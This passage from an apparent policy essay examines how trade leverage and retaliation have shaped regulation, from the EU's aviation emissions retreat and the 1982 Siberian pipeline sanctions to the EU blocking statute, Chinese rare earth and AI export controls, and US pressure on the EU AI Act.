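On 12 November 2012 the European Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" and enforce the scheme only on flights within Europe for a year. Council of the EU's *EU/ETS Aviation* (2012) gives the official reason as significant progress three days earlier in talks at ICAO, the UN aviation agency. But the announcement came a day before Congress passed its bill. Four days afterwards, the president of Airbus wrote to China's top aviation official that the company had been "very active" in supporting China's preference for a global scheme, according to Transport & Environment,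 a campaign group that cites Reuters. China Eastern Airlines ordered 60 Airbus aircraft within weeks.

Vihma and van Asselt caution that large aircraft deals depend on many things and that Airbus itself stoked fears of a trade war. Still, retaliation explains the retreat better than the ICAO talks do. When the Commission later proposed charging foreign flights only for the part of each flight in European airspace, Germany, France and Britain wanted to keep exempting them entirely. The smaller scheme covered 84 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, down from 210 million.

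The airlines were less of an obstacle than their governments. The vast majority of airlines from all over the world complied with the reduced scheme. Bradford's theory explains why a company would pay a euro or two per passenger to keep flying to Paris, but it explains less about cases where a foreign government punishes a different European company until the rule is dropped.

Foreign flights are still exempt. In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending carbon charges from 2029 to routes to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, which includes the Middle East and North Africa. Flights from the United States and China would stay exempt, according to Euronews' *International flights set to pay carbon costs under EU ETS review* (2026). *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the proposal at ICAO's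 assembly in November. ICAO had already complained that it would undermine the only global measure on aviation emissions, according to Lecca's *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (2026). Whatever the reason for the distance limit, it spares the EU another fight with the United States and China, which did most to defeat the first scheme.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred American companies from supplying equipment for a new pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were making much of the equipment with American technology, so in June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies working under American licences. BIS uses similar reasoning today to claim authority over chips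 made in Taiwan.

*Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) reports that European companies at first moved to comply with the American embargo. Their governments then stopped them. On 2 August 1982, the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, announced in Parliament that he had forbidden four companies to obey it (Hansard, 1982). About 3,000 British jobs depended on the embargoed work. One of the four companies, John Brown Engineering, was in Clydebank, a Scottish town with unemployment close to 20%. France threatened to requisition the factories of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of an American company, and fill the order itself.

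The United States banned trade with the companies that delivered. But those companies had American customers and suppliers, and members of Congress began to consider a law to lift the penalties. Europeans were also angry that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to give up industrial contracts.

On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions. He said in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that the allies had agreed to stricter controls on strategic trade and would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. That afternoon, a reporter suggested that he had caved in and that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing" (separate transcript, Reagan Library, 1982). Reagan denied it, but the British and French foreign ministers said that the United States had made the decision alone.

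Minutes published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation suggest that both accounts were partly true. Four days before the announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz told the National Security Council that the allies had been careful not to discuss the pipeline sanctions during the talks, so the allies could feel that they weren't negotiating under duress, and the American government could present the result as an agreement. The agreement did little to restrain trade at first. European companies signed contracts worth $1.5 billion with the Soviet Union over the next six months.

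The American threat was also weak because it wouldn't have stopped the pipeline. US government studies concluded that newly industrialised countries could replace most of the lost Western exports and that the Soviet Union would find ways to pay for the technology it needed. European governments could tell voters that obeying the US would eliminate jobs in Clydebank without stopping the pipeline.

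In 2020, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, and no government ordered it to continue. Controlling the supply of AI chips gives more leverage than controlling the supply of gas turbines did, because the best chips are harder to replace. But an allied government that wants a sale to go ahead can still obstruct a cutoff, as the Dutch government is trying to do over ASML.

### A general order to disobey

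In 1996 the EU adopted a blocking statute that forbids all European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions laws listed in its annex, much as Cockfield had forbidden four companies to comply with sanctions. The statute also lets companies claim damages for losses the sanctions cause them, and it prevents foreign judgments based on the listed laws from taking effect in the EU. A company can apply for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's, according to a Commission report published by IPEX.

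The biggest test came in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The EU added the renewed American sanctions to its list that summer. The oil company Total, the shipping company Maersk and the carmakers Peugeot and Daimler decided to leave Iran anyway. The French newspaper La Croix, quoted by Kern, concluded that they feared American sanctions more than "the EU's wrath".

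Companies had good reason to follow the American sanctions rather than the European blocking statute. Under German law, the maximum fine for breaking the statute was €500,000, while the French bank BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, a company could avoid even the German fine by giving an economic excuse for leaving Iran and not mentioning the sanctions.

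The European Court of Justice made that somewhat harder in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank with a branch in Hamburg. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions. It also told the German courts to consider whether forcing Telekom to continue the contracts would be disproportionate. Telekom had a strong argument that it would be, because its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

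The European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) noted doubts that the statute could offset the sanctions, but thought updating it sent an important political message. In 1982 European governments gave specific orders to companies that had equipment to deliver, then treated the penalties as a dispute between governments. The statute instead leaves each company to weigh a small European fine against the loss of its American business. Nephew also finds European governments less willing to confront Washington than they were in 1982.

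The EU is now deciding whether to use its blocking statute again. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court in The Hague on its sanctions list. Shortly before, Duval (2026) had argued in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* that the statute could work better this time, because companies that supply the court with meals or electricity have much less to lose in America than banks that traded with Iran. That is probably true of a caterer, but it is less true of the banks, insurers and technology companies that the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) lists among those at risk.

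The sanctions give companies six months to wind down their dealings with the court. In early November, *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) was still urging the Commission to activate the statute before that period ends.

The blocking statute would be little help if the US government forbade American developers to comply with the AI Act. The statute could bind a developer's subsidiary in Dublin, but not the parent company in San Francisco that trains and controls the model.

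### China copies the American method

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States. In September the US government extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, a change it called the affiliates rule. In October China announced much broader rare earth controls, which Calcara (2026) describes in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* as a response to that rule.

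The new controls closely followed American export law.

| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Usually covered above 25% of the product's value | Covered from 0.1%, for listed rare earth products |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Covered if made with listed American technology | Covered if made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology |
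| Subsidiaries of restricted companies | Covered from 50% ownership | Covered from 50% ownership |

A German manufacturer selling €10,000 of magnets to a customer in France could have needed a Chinese licence if the magnets contained €10 of listed Chinese material. China's rules also required case-by-case review for the most advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. If China had enforced the rules strictly, it could have disrupted the supply chain that gives the United States its leverage over AI.

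President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and new controls on software. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The short extension lets China keep the rules as a threat while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal.

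China's rare earth restrictions may have won it more than the suspension. Calcara notes reports that they influenced the American decisions to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. If so, the US government relaxed a national security control to keep factories supplied with magnets. A safety condition on chip exports would face the same pressure and would probably have fewer defenders in Washington than the controls on China do.

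Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and appliances, came under pressure from the same two governments. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that let him block the company's decisions. He said he wanted to keep technology and production in Europe. A Dutch court separately suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to get an exemption.

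China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips. These chips often cost a few cents each, but the shortage forced Honda to cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned of stoppages. China began to allow exports again after the Trump-Xi meeting, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's suspension of the chief executive remained in place, and the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company continued to fight over supplies.

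The affair shows that leverage depends little on how advanced a product is. A carmaker can't quickly replace even a very cheap chip, because it has to test and approve the substitute first. The Netherlands backed down over parts that cost less than a cup of coffee, even though it is home to ASML.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

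The draft is narrower than the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models at all. It would also give China little immediate leverage over Europe, because the Chinese models that Europeans use most are free to download. Its main effect could come later. If Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, a European company that switched to them to escape American pressure could find that the next version needs a licence from Beijing.

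China's commerce ministry said one aim of the draft controls was to prevent misuse. They would be relevant to safety if licences depended on how a buyer tested or protected a model, but so far they mainly give the ministry a say over where the technology goes.

### American threats against EU digital rules

The EU has faced American pressure over its digital laws since early 2025. A joint trade statement on 21 August 2025 limited American tariffs on most European goods to 15%. In return, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement didn't mention the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation.

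Four days later, President Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. The US government has therefore explicitly threatened to withhold chips to get other countries' technology rules removed. Supply leverage can weaken safety rules as easily as it can strengthen them, although its supporters usually imagine it strengthening them.

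The threats have worked better on some governments than others. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU kept enforcing its laws, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business and X €120 million that December under its law on online platforms. The US government answered the second fine with visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law. It also named European companies it might restrict in return, among them SAP, Spotify and Mistral.

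American retaliation could cost Europe far more than an AI Act fine would cost a developer. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on those goods by ten percentage points would add about €53 billion a year in duties if trade stayed the same, roughly six times the largest fine Alphabet could face under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In practice, trade would fall and American buyers would pay part of the tariff. But German carmakers and French winemakers would bear much of the cost of a dispute about AI, and they would ask their governments to end it.

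### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the dates are now December 2027 and August 2028. People in Brussels called this "stopping the clock", the phrase the Commission had used for its retreat over airlines.

The evidence for American influence is mostly timing. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. The trade statement and Trump's threats came in August, and the proposal to delay followed in November. That month, the Financial Times reported that a senior EU official had described talks with the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act.

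But Europeans had also been asking for a delay. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had already asked for a pause, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, backed a delay to the high-risk rules in September.

Companies also lacked the technical standards that the Act lets them follow to show compliance. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish these by April 2025 but missed the deadline by well over a year. Without the standards, a maker of medical scanners would have had to guess how much testing or record-keeping was enough, and might have had to redo the work later.

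The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing of the delay. It delayed the high-risk rules, which fall heavily on European manufacturers, banks and employers. The duties for general-purpose models matter most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the US government had objected to the code of practice for these models. Those duties still started on schedule in August 2025, as did the Commission's power to enforce them a year later. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would more likely have delayed the rules for general-purpose models.

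American pressure was therefore probably a minor cause of the delay. It may have made the Commission more willing to give European industry what it wanted, and may have helped turn a short technical extension into a 16-month one. But the unfinished standards would probably have forced some delay anyway. The proposal also didn't satisfy the US government. Five days after the Commission published it, Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower steel tariffs.

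A fine under the AI Act, or an order under it to withdraw a model, would be a much clearer test. If the Commission found that OpenAI had broken the Act and then dropped the case during trade talks, it would be hard to blame that decision on missing standards.

### What Europe could withhold

The EU created its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023 for this kind of dispute, after China blocked trade with Lithuania over its ties with Taiwan. The law defines coercion as restricting, or threatening to restrict, trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state change a particular decision. A threat to impose tariffs unless the EU repeals a digital law fits that definition well.

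The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. EU governments decide by qualified majority whether it counts as coercion, usually within eight to ten weeks. They need at least 15 of the 27 members, representing 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute through talks.
4. If the talks fail, it can impose countermeasures unless a qualified majority of governments objects.

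Countermeasures can include tariffs, export controls, exclusion from public contracts and limits on services or intellectual property rights. Services are the most promising target, because in 2024 the United States sold the EU about €148 billion more in services than it bought. Unlike a tariff on bourbon, a limit on American cloud or AI companies would hurt an industry the US government cares about.

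The process is slow, though, and an American tariff could have been in force for half a year by the time the EU had completed the first two steps. Large exporters to the United States, such as Germany, Italy and Ireland, also have more to lose from escalation than most members. The EU didn't use the instrument during the tariff dispute of 2025. In January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, President Macron of France called on the EU to use it. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO. The prospect of European countermeasures may have helped, but share prices had also fallen sharply.

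Some people think Europe has other bargaining power because American companies want its factories, engineering knowledge and industrial data, which it could trade for secure access to American models. The economist Caffarra (2026) calls this idea a trap in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. She argues that bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and that a factory loses them once it has built its operations around one American model. The developer could then raise prices or change the terms, and no contract would protect the factory for long.

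Her argument is convincing about individual companies, since replacing a model that runs through every part of a factory would be slow and expensive, but less so about Europe as a whole before companies become that dependent. ASML already has the kind of bargaining power she describes, because its customers have no alternative. The Dutch government could restrict ASML's exports to the United States, as Boekestijn proposes, but this would first hurt Intel, Micron and the TSMC factories in Arizona, and Washington could respond by withholding the American parts that ASML's machines contain.

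Caffarra also points out that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap with the best American ones and are spreading in Europe. A hospital that can switch to an open model loses less if the Commission takes an American one off the market, which makes the Commission's threat to do so more credible. But running an open model takes computing power, and most European customers rent theirs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Until Europe has more data centres of its own, the US government could answer the withdrawal of a model by restricting the chips and cloud services that European users would need to run its replacement.
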